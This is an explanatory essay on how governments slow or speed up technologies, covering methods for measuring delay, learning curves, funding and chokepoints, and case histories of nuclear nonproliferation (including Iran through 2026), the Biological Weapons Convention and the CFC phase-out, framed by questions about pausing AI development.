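# Slowing and accelerating technologies on purpose: the historical record and what it implies for AI safety

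## What slowing or speeding up a technology means and how the effect is measured

Governments, scientists and campaigners have often tried to slow or accelerate technologies. *Slowing* a technology means deliberately making it arrive, improve or spread later than it otherwise would. Treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, bans on human cloning and limits on the export of strong encryption all aim to do this. *Accelerating* a technology means deliberately making it arrive, improve or spread earlier, as governments tried to do when they ordered vaccines before anyone knew they would work.

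When a technology looks dangerous, people can try to slow it down or to speed up its safeguards. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes this choice for artificial intelligence: people can try to build a safe machine before somebody builds a disastrous one, or try to stop anyone from building the disastrous one. Grace allows that the two might be complementary. Doing both, so that protective technologies gain on dangerous ones, is called differential technological development.

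Delay helps most when somebody uses the time. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through a scenario in which an AI lab must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe under a ceiling and finish within 30 months, before a rival overtakes it. Without protection, the risk from the lab's final model would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve that risk almost six times. If the lab used all its chips for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole job about 17. If the research were half as productive, the job would take 34 months, and the lab would miss its deadline even if it did nothing else. Gan took the inputs from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces risk.

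Waiting can also help when nobody is working on a safeguard, because some side effects show up only after enough time has passed. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) calls this learning by waiting and distinguishes it from learning by doing, where people find out what a technology does by using it more. Learning by doing risks irreversible harm, while learning by waiting postpones the benefits.

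Slowing science as a whole also slows the development of defences. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a world in which large organisations have the newest capabilities and small ones get them after a lag. If science grows at rate g and the lag is T years, the ratio of defensive to offensive capability rises with (1 + g)^T. With a ten-year lag, growth of 2% a year gives the defenders an edge of about 22%, and growth of 1% gives them about 10%. This edge depends on the lag, and would vanish if AI gave small groups immediate access to the newest capabilities. The result also has little bearing on a ban on one dangerous technology that leaves the rest of science alone.

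### Four stages, three outcomes

A government can slow or speed up a technology at four stages. Research establishes that something is possible, and development turns the finding into a working product or weapon. Deployment puts it to use, and spread carries it to more users and countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter's older division into invention, innovation and diffusion. The four-stage version splits innovation into development and deployment, because a state may tolerate a prototype and still refuse to license it.

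A policy that works at one stage may not affect the others. A country may ban sales of a product while its laboratories keep improving it, and an export ban does not limit the exporter's own stock.

Technologies spread slowly even when nobody opposes them. Fink and colleagues estimated adoption lags, the wait before a new technology reaches a given country, for 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. The lag averaged 41 years and fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 for those from after 2000. So a country that went ten years without a technology may have experienced an ordinary lag rather than chosen restraint.

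Intervention can have three outcomes: the technology may arrive late, it may never arrive (or at least not during the period observed), or engineers may switch to another design that does the same job with less harm. The common claim that nobody can stop a technology tends to conflate these outcomes. Dugoua (2025), in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, found evidence of the third outcome after the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals, when research and invention on the alternatives increased.

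Two further terms describe decisions rather than their effects. *Restraint* is a decision not to develop or use a technology that the actor could pursue and has some reason to want. A *moratorium* is a halt declared to be temporary. Either can lead to a delay, a lasting halt or little change.

### Delay against a date that nobody observed

The effect of a policy on timing is a subtraction:

delay = actual date − counterfactual date

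The *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the policy. If a product reached the market in 1992 but would otherwise have done so in 1980, the policy delayed it by twelve years. A negative delay means acceleration. The actual date is usually easy to find, but the counterfactual date is always an estimate, and most disagreements about whether a policy worked are about that estimate.

A ban can delay a technology by much less time than the ban lasts, as Gan's model shows. The model assumes that a lab's compute (its chips, data centres and electricity) doubles every six months whatever the lab does, and that research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to research. At full speed, the lab needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes the top human experts. Suppose it stops all such research for the first 12 months and then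 resumes its usual practice. It now has four times the compute, so it works twice as fast at any given level of capability and, by Gan's equations, finishes at about 23 months. The 12-month pause therefore delays the early milestones by almost 12 months but the last one by only about five.

The length of a ban can also be an underestimate of the delay it causes. A two-year ban may set a field back five years if the teams break up and the investors leave.

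*Tractability* is how much lasting change in a technology's timing a given amount of money and political effort buys, and how reliably. Five questions get at it:

1. How many years did the technology lose or gain?
2. Over what territory?
3. How long did the change last?
4. What did it cost, counting the benefits that people went without?
5. How confident can anyone be that the policy was the cause?

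A single measure can miss part of a policy's effect. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) examined limits on US federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. After 2003, elite American institutions and Americans with foreign partners drove the country's work in the field. The policy had changed who did the research and with whom, which a national total would not show.

Cause is the hardest of the five to establish. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022), a survey of technologies that states delayed or abandoned, found it difficult to tell whether a programme ended because of risk, treaty commitments, cost, bureaucratic infighting or a belief that the technology would not work. Only some of these motives count as restraint, so it would be a mistake to treat every abandoned programme as an example of it. Maas also describes the opposite mistake, in which later observers see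 that a state gave up a weapon and conclude that the weapon was never viable. Since unbuilt technologies leave few traces, any list of cases is also a biased sample.

### Comparing a restricted field with a free one

Researchers seldom have arrival dates for enough technologies to compare them. Instead, they count papers or patents, or track prices, and they estimate what would have happened without the policy from a group it didn't affect. The usual method is *difference-in-differences*. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as probably the most popular way to estimate cause and effect without a true experiment.

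Take an invented example. A government restricts one field of science and leaves a similar field free.

| | Papers before | Papers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted field | 100 | 80 | −20 |
| Similar free field | 100 | 130 | +30 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −50 |

The restricted field fell from 100 papers to 80, so a before-and-after comparison shows a loss of 20. But the free field grew by 30 papers over the same period, and the restricted field would presumably have grown by 30 too, to 130. Its output was 50 papers, or 38%, below that estimate.

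*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions that must hold for the subtraction to work, each of which can fail in the history of technology.

The two fields must have been on parallel trends, meaning that they would have changed by the same amount without the policy, even if they started at different levels. This condition is hard to meet for bans, because a field often attracts a ban when it is taking off. If the restricted field would have reached 160 papers without the ban, the true shortfall is 80. Researchers commonly check whether the two trends matched in earlier years, but Roth and colleagues warn that such tests often have too little statistical power to detect a mismatch.

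The method is accurate only if nobody reacted to the restriction before it took effect. If some scientists saw it coming and left early, the starting figure of 100 is already too low, and the method understates the damage.

The policy must not affect the comparison group. Suppose 15 of the free field's 30 extra papers came from scientists who had moved from the restricted field. Without them the free field would have reached 115 papers, so the real shortfall is 35, or about 30%. Because scientists, companies and money do move, any study of a technology ban is likely to have this fault.

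The standard calculation of uncertainty relies on many treated groups and many untreated ones, but a treaty or a national ban often provides only one treated group. One way around this is to compare the treated place with a synthetic control, a weighted combination of untreated places that resembles it. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* uses this method to study acceleration. California allocated $3 billion over ten years to stem-cell research from 2004, and the state then produced 20% more publications in the field than its synthetic control.

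Even a sound estimate of missing papers must be converted into years to measure the delay. If a breakthrough needs 1,000 papers' worth of work, a field publishing 130 papers a year reaches it in 7.7 years. A restriction that cuts output by 38%, to 80 papers a year, raises that to 12.5 years, a delay of about five years. This calculation unrealistically treats every paper as equally useful. A few key results may matter more than all the rest, and they may come from a country the policy didn't reach.

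### Why limits on use can slow improvement

Slowing deployment might seem to leave the technology itself alone. Often it does not, because many products get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed this in aeroplanes, and economists now write the *learning curve* as:

C(x) = C0 (x/x0)^(−b)

Here x is cumulative production, the number of units made so far, and C(x) is the unit cost after x units. C0 is the unit cost at a starting level x0, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) defines the learning rate as the share of the cost that disappears with each doubling, which is 1 − 2^(−b). Wright's aeroplanes had a learning rate of 20%. Estimates for energy technologies also centre on about 20% but vary widely, according to *Innovation, technology development and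 transfer*, a chapter by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel.

If cost falls 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, then after four doublings, when cumulative production has grown sixteenfold, cost is 41% of its original level (0.8⁴).

A rule that limits use also limits production, and so postpones the doublings. Suppose cumulative production would double every two years, which brings the cost down to 41% after eight years. If a restriction stretches each doubling to four years, the cost after eight years is still 64%, and it reaches 41% only after sixteen. High cost then discourages buyers, which holds production down further. A subsidy sets off the same process in the other direction.

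This assumes that production causes costs to fall. Production and cost could also be correlated because falling prices attract buyers, or because progress elsewhere lowers costs over time. In ordinary markets, production grows so steadily that statisticians cannot easily separate its effect from that of time.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, avoided this difficulty by using data on American weapons production in the Second World War. The military bought what the battlefield required, largely regardless of price, and production soared and then dropped. Monthly output of Ford's M-20 armoured car, for example, peaked at 400 in September 1943 and had fallen sharply by the following spring, yet the labour needed per car kept declining. Using data on more than 500 products and monthly records for ships, aircraft and vehicles, they attributed about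 half of the fall in costs to accumulated experience and half to a trend that would have continued anyway.

In the example, if only half of the improvement comes from production, a rule that halves the pace of doubling cuts the pace of improvement by a quarter. The cost then reaches 41% after about eleven years instead of the sixteen given by the simple learning curve, and the delay shrinks from eight years to less than three. Subsidies meant to speed up progress would also have less effect than the simple curve predicts. Products also differed widely in how much they improved with experience.

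According to *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021), the learning curve holds only once a technology is on the market. Before then, costs follow no such pattern and may even rise, so the curve cannot be used to predict what happens when a government stops a technology in the laboratory.

### Money, bottlenecks and inspection

Governments that want a technology sooner can use push funding or pull funding. *Push funding* pays for research or production capacity before anyone knows whether the product will work. *Pull funding* is money promised for a successful product, such as a guaranteed purchase or a prize. The Center for Global Development's *Can Pull Financing Support Both Climate and Development Goals?* compares push funding to backing a particular horse, and pull funding to marking a finishing line and seeing who crosses it. With pull funding, the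 developers bear the cost of failure. Sayed and Snyder show in a formal model that pull funding also attracts firms with private reasons to expect success, but those firms can then keep more of the money as profit. Either kind of funding can be cheaper, depending on the case.

Governments that want to delay a technology or keep it out of certain hands look for a *chokepoint*, an input that is scarce, hard to make and controlled by few suppliers, so that denying access to it holds back the whole technology. When governments rely on an agreement, they need *verification*, a way for each party to check that the others are keeping it.

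How good verification has to be depends on how quickly a country could gain from cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, imagines two countries that agree to halt work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. At the start of the halt, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the leader. Because computing power keeps growing, the same secret effort would take less than six months if it began two years later. Inspectors could take most of a year to investigate their suspicions at the start, but after two years they and their government would have about half as long to find a violation and respond to it.

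## Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading, and the weaker control of biological weapons

In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy told reporters that by the 1970s an American president might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 countries had nuclear weapons. Four countries had them at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since acquired them, bringing today's total to nine. South Africa also built six bombs but dismantled them around 1990.

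The gap of six to sixteen countries between Kennedy's figure and the actual number may overstate the effect of policy. Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests and had reason to stress the danger. Forecasts of that period also paid more attention to which countries could build a bomb than to which ones wanted to.

A count of actual programmes is a better guide, though historians disagree on the numbers because governments hide such work. Roughly thirty countries have looked into building nuclear weapons, fewer than twenty made a serious attempt, and ten succeeded. Sweden, Switzerland, Yugoslavia, Argentina, Brazil, South Korea, Taiwan, Iraq and Libya all gave up at some stage. Nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since, according to Brown University's profile of Nicholas Miller, a political scientist who studies the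 subject.

### The Baruch Plan

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons was also the most ambitious. In 1946 a committee working for the US State Department proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and carry out every dangerous nuclear activity. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, added penalties that no great power could veto. Under the plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, but the Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy them first.

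The two governments never agreed on the order of these steps. Under Baruch's terms, Stalin would have had to admit inspectors and give up the Soviet programme while the United States kept the only existing arsenal. Even after the last American bomb was gone, American scientists would still have known how to make another. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews later explanations of the failure. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Zaidi and Dafoe also point to the start of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics.

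Soviet scientists tested a bomb in August 1949, so the plan did nothing to delay them. Better terms might not have helped, since Stalin had ordered an all-out programme within weeks of Hiroshima. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. They argue that the treaty became possible only when the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. By then the superpowers were no longer offering to give up their own weapons first.

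### Controlling the material

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making this fissile material is the hardest part of building one, as it was for the Manhattan Project. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from published sources. They produced a credible design in about three years, but they would have had no way to make the fissile material. Enrichment plants are expensive, and few companies make their specialised parts. Plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to extract it from the spent fuel. Fissile material is therefore a chokepoint, and people who want to control AI through its chips have adopted the same approach.

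Civil nuclear power makes the spread of nuclear weapons harder to control because it uses much of the same equipment. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235. Centrifuges raise the share to about 4% for power-station fuel and about 90% for a bomb. Most of the work comes early, because the early steps have to process far more material than the later ones. A country that legally enriches uranium to 4% for fuel has already done about two-thirds of the work needed to bring that uranium to weapons grade. At 60%, about 98% of the work is done.

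The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is a bargain based on this overlap. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and they promise to pursue disarmament. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspection, and in return they gain access to peaceful nuclear technology. The treaty has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

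Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, check a plant's records against their own measurements, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. They aim to detect missing material before a government can turn it into a weapon, and they treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as enough to make a bomb. For two decades they looked mainly at sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they learned that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had run a large secret programme, and in 1997 the agency introduced an additional, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

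No country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and only North Korea has withdrawn, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That record is impressive, but it does not settle whether the inspections held anyone back, because governments with no interest in the bomb would have the same record.

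Exporting countries added a second barrier. In 1974 a group of them published a "trigger list" of nuclear equipment that they would sell only if the buyer agreed to have it inspected. The same year India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which called for restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. In 1992 they extended the rules to industrial goods that also have nuclear uses, such as certain machine tools.

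Besides these limits on what a country can make or buy, American alliances gave some countries less reason to want a bomb. West Germany, Japan and South Korea each had a dangerous neighbour and the industry to build a bomb eventually, and the United States promised to defend them. Such promises are not always enough, since Britain and France built bombs despite being American allies. The protector can also threaten to withdraw its support. When South Korea tried to buy a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s, American officials warned that it could lose both reactor financing and the wider security relationship. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976. American pressure also ended Taiwan's programme, though only in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese scientist had defected with details of it.

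### Did these policies cause the slowdown?

Researchers know when each country joined the treaty, which ought to make it the easiest of these policies to study, but they can't simply compare members with non-members because countries choose for themselves whether to join. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three groups of members. Some governments never wanted the bomb and gave up nothing by signing. Others wanted it and signed under pressure, after which inspections and the threat of punishment held them back. A third group joined under one set of leaders and regretted it under the next. The treaty changed the behaviour of only the last two groups, and no dataset records which group a country belongs to, because a government that wants the bomb has every reason to hide it.

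Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu surveyed 13 statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), they tried to improve on these studies by comparing similar cases. They treated each country in each year as a separate case, estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty given its circumstances, and paired member cases with non-member cases that were similar on this and other measures. CSIS reports that in the matched sample, non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members.

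If the whole difference were causal, the treaty would have prevented more than four-fifths of the attempts. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that their model cannot fully capture how much a government wants the bomb. They calculated that an unmeasured difference would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the result, but a smaller one could still shrink the effect considerably. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer available, and adds that the question may never have a firm answer.

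If Japan forgoes nuclear weapons partly because South Korea does, the treaty also affects countries other than the one that signs it. Even a well-matched comparison between members and non-members would miss any reassurance that the treaty gave to everyone. The comparison group is again contaminated, but here that could make the policy look weaker than it was.

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller 2014) argues that the apparently poor record of sanctions against nuclear programmes is misleading, because it leaves out the governments that were deterred by the threat of sanctions. In the late 1970s the US Congress passed laws that made this threat credible. A rational leader whose country depended on American trade or protection would then decide not to start a programme. Only isolated regimes would go ahead, and they were the least likely to give in once sanctions were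 imposed. If the threat deterred ten governments and three others defied it, for example, a study of imposed sanctions would include only the three failures.

Miller tested this using a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new dataset of American sanctions, and the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. The results supported the prediction. Since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to halt programmes already under way but have deterred countries from starting new ones. The most persuasive evidence is that this deterrent effect was strongest among countries that relied on the United States, because a general loss of interest in nuclear weapons would not obviously follow that pattern. The timing is weaker evidence because suppliers tightened their export rules and many countries joined the NPT in the same years, so a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate the effects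 of the three policies.

Export controls are harder to credit with preventing proliferation outright, since several countries got round them. Lisa Langdon Koch argues in *Frustration and Delay* (2019) that their main benefit was indirect. They rarely stopped a determined government, but they made its programme slower and more expensive by forcing it to make parts it would rather have bought. A longer programme gives other countries more time to discover it and apply pressure, and gives its own leaders more chances to change their minds.

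Nuclear weapons programmes launched after 1970 took longer and succeeded less often than earlier ones. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Jacques Hymans counted seven countries that launched dedicated weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten countries that launched projects after 1970, three succeeded, and they took about 17 years on average.

Hymans attributes this mostly to bad management and less to nonproliferation policy. Building a bomb takes years of patient work by scientists whom politicians leave alone. Many of the later entrants were dictatorships with weak institutions, whose leaders demanded quick results, rewarded loyalty over competence and threw programmes into confusion. Libya, for example, bought centrifuge parts from abroad and left many of them in their boxes.

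Libya obtained the equipment and still failed, which counts against export controls as the main explanation. But export controls and poor management overlap as explanations. A well-run supplier can make up for a badly run customer by delivering a finished plant with trained staff, and export controls made such deliveries rare. Governments had to assemble parts from many sellers and solve the problems themselves, and poor management does the most damage in that kind of work. The 17-year average also rests on only three countries, so it is much stronger evidence of a delay of several years than of how much each explanation contributed.

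### Four failures and the arsenals that remained

India never signed the treaty, and its 1974 test relied on a reactor that its foreign supplier could not take back. After India tested weapons openly in 1998, the United States imposed sanctions, then lifted most of them within a few years. The Nuclear Suppliers Group was formed in response to the 1974 test, but in 2008 it exempted India from its main rule, which showed that a country that waited long enough could recover much of what it had lost.

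Pakistan found a way around the chokepoint. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor in the 1970s, took home European centrifuge designs and a list of the companies that made the parts. Pakistani agents then bought components one by one, often before exporting countries had put them on a control list. The United States at first imposed sanctions, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, it needed Pakistan's help. For most of the 1980s, successive administrations waived the sanctions or certified that Pakistan had no bomb.

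Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a network that operated for well over a decade before American and British agencies broke it up in 2003 and 2004. Governments could buy from it a secret technology that had taken European engineers years to develop. Export controls are designed for suppliers that are governments, or companies that governments can police. Khan's network drew on a new supplier outside the group of states that had agreed to those controls, and on businesses in countries with lax export laws.

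North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors detected a mismatch between its account of its plutonium and their measurements. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production for about eight years, in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The freeze probably delayed the bomb by several years at a modest cost. A reviewer for H-Diplo/ISSF, an academic forum, notes in discussing earlier work by Miller and Vipin Narang that most theories of international relations did not predict the programme's success.

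The recognised nuclear powers have also kept their weapons. The world had just under 40,000 nuclear warheads when the NPT opened for signature and about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The total has since fallen to about 12,000, mostly because of agreements between Washington and Moscow and the end of the Cold War. China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2019. The treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries but did not stop the countries that already had them from making more.

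### When inspection helps an attacker

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that rivals agree to so little arms control because inspection that can expose cheating can also help an enemy plan an attack. Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons may also see where a government's other forces are, how weak they are and how to bomb them. An agreement needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather use what it has learned to attack.

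Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that watches it. In each period the first state can pay a cost k for a chance λ of getting the new weapon. If the attempt fails, the other state notices it with probability τ. Keeping the agreement saves both sides the cost of an arms race or a war, and S is the value of what they save. G is what the cheat gains if it gets the weapon, compared with being caught and punished, and δ is the weight that states give to the next period. Cheating does not pay if:

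δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is the most that a cheating country can lose, multiplied by the probability that it is caught. The right side is what it expects to gain. With invented values of S = 10, G = 50, k = 1 and δ = 0.99, inspectors must have at least a 33% chance of noticing a weapon programme that has a 10% chance of succeeding in each period. If the programme's chance of success is 20%, they need at least an 87% chance of noticing it. A technically advanced country is more likely to succeed, so an agreement with one requires much closer inspection.

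This sets a minimum for τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed nothing else of military value, the two states could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat, because they could raise τ as far as necessary. But if openness also improves the other side's prospects in a war, there is a maximum too, above which that side would do better to attack than to keep the agreement. When the minimum exceeds the maximum, no agreement is possible.

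The model also helps to explain why nuclear inspection has worked as well as it has. Enrichment plants and reactors are large, few and slow to produce fissile material, and civilian organisations often run them. Turning that material into a weapon is a small, quick job that engineers could do at any of dozens of military bases and disguise as work on conventional explosives. Coe and Vaynman show that this difference makes a ban on producing the material easier to inspect than a ban on making the weapon. By concentrating on the material, the IAEA can stay out of most places where a government keeps its other secrets.

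Coe and Vaynman's main nuclear case is Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its forbidden weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. American intelligence agencies knew how well Iraq had hidden its earlier work, so they took the lack of evidence as a sign of further concealment. Iraq and the United States would both have been better off with verified disarmament than with the 2003 war. The same conflict between verification and security appears in their other cases, the arms competitions between the world wars and during the Cold War. Together with Iraq, these account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries.

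That figure measures all the arming that took place where the problem arose, and the problem may not have caused all of it. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a deal only because the available inspections are too weak to satisfy them. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role. Her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, as the New Books Network summarises it, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make rivals more willing to reach an agreement.

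### Iran after the strikes

Iran is the hardest current test of the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Under a 2015 agreement, it limited its uranium enrichment and accepted close inspection in return for sanctions relief. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began enriching uranium to 60%. Miller (2019) recommended that governments make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful if they want sanctions to remain useful. A government has little reason to give up a programme if it expects the sanctions to return.

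On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in (Murphy, 2026). The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors have still not visited another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared just before the strikes. Their first visit was due on the day the bombing began.

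Estimating how many years the attacks set Iran back requires knowing what happened to its uranium, and nobody outside Iran can check. The IAEA's last estimate of the most highly enriched stock, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish the stock's present size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). If enriched further, 440.9 kilograms would be enough for about ten bombs. The strikes destroyed machinery that Iran would need years to replace, but they also ended the inspections that would have shown whether Iran was trying to replace it.

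Inspectors' access recovered a little and then got worse. By November 2025 they had returned to many of the sites that the strikes had missed, the agency's director general told its board (IAEA, 2025). A second war began on 28 February 2026. An interim agreement between Washington and Tehran that June raised hopes of renewed inspections (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). By September, however, Iran had gone a full reporting period without letting inspectors into any nuclear facility, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Inspectors gained access to the Bushehr power station for four days later that month.

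The IAEA's board had put off referring Iran to the UN Security Council several times in the hope that Iran would cooperate. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 for referral, with eight abstentions, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*. It was the first referral of Iran in twenty years. Observers regarded it as largely symbolic because China and Russia, which opposed it, can veto any new sanctions, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

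Iran's stated reasons for refusing closely match Coe and Vaynman's theory. It told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear sites. It also asked for guarantees that nobody would misuse the inspectors' information (Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Fear of attack may not be the real motive, since a government hiding uranium for a bomb would give the same explanation. This uncertainty is part of the problem the theory describes, and two rounds of bombing have made it harder to resolve. In November 2026 Iranian MPs were debating whether to leave the NPT (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

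The dispute also caused the treaty's 2026 review conference in New York to fail. Members were there to review how the treaty was working. The United States insisted on a sentence that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats cited in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), Iran refused and objected that the final draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. The conference president gave up on 22 May without putting the text to a decision. Meanwhile, the five recognised nuclear powers had worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. The first draft had mentioned a ban on using nuclear weapons first and a successor to New START, the expired treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, but the last version mentioned neither, according to the United Nations.

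This was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed document. Its president called the result disastrous for the regime. The practical damage is less certain, since the treaty's legal obligations continue without one and no country left the treaty after the failures of 2015 and 2022. An Iranian withdrawal would matter much more, because it would end Iran's legal duty to admit inspectors and would be the first by a country with enough highly enriched uranium for several bombs.

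### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in 1969, partly because officials doubted that such weapons added much to a nuclear arsenal. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the power to veto an investigation.

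The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s Biopreparat, which outwardly made medicines and vaccines, developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. At its height the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. Those governments got their first detailed account of the programme in 1989, when the Soviet scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

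Iraq also hid most of its biological weapons programme, even with UN inspectors in the country, and this discovery too depended on a defector. Coe and Vaynman note that the hidden parts came to light only after Saddam's son-in-law defected in a family quarrel.

An inspectorate would have struggled to do better, because biological weapons require nothing like fissile material. A small sample of bacteria can grow into a large stock in days, in fermenters that can also make vaccines. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, when a weapon is small, quick to make and similar to civilian products, inspections must be very intrusive to have the same chance of catching a cheat, and so they expose more military and commercial secrets.

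Governments ran into this difficulty when they tried to strengthen the convention. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to visit one another's sites. Russia kept its military laboratories closed, and demanded access to Western sites in return for the visits it had allowed. The visits stopped within a few years. In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating inspection rules. The United States said the draft rules would not catch cheats and would put military and business secrets at risk. It rejected them in 2001, and the convention still has no inspectors.

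## Phasing out CFCs while replacements were developed

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that do not burn, corrode metal or poison people. Manufacturers first used them in refrigerators in 1928, to replace toxic or flammable coolants. CFCs were cheap to make, and companies soon put them in air conditioners, spray cans, insulating foam and the fluids that clean microchips. Governments have since ended almost all CFC production under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Unlike the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five countries keep their weapons, the protocol binds every country.

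### From spray cans to a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. CFCs are stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules.

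Nobody had yet observed any such damage, but a few governments acted on the hypothesis where CFCs were cheap to replace. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Switzerland and the Scandinavian countries introduced similar bans. Pump sprays and roll-on deodorants worked just as well. CFCs were harder to replace in other uses, and when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a freeze on those in 1980, American industry blocked it. Chemical companies had begun to research substitutes in the late 1970s, but expected them to cost two to five times as much as CFCs. Dugoua recounts that the companies dropped this work around 1981, when regulation no longer looked likely.

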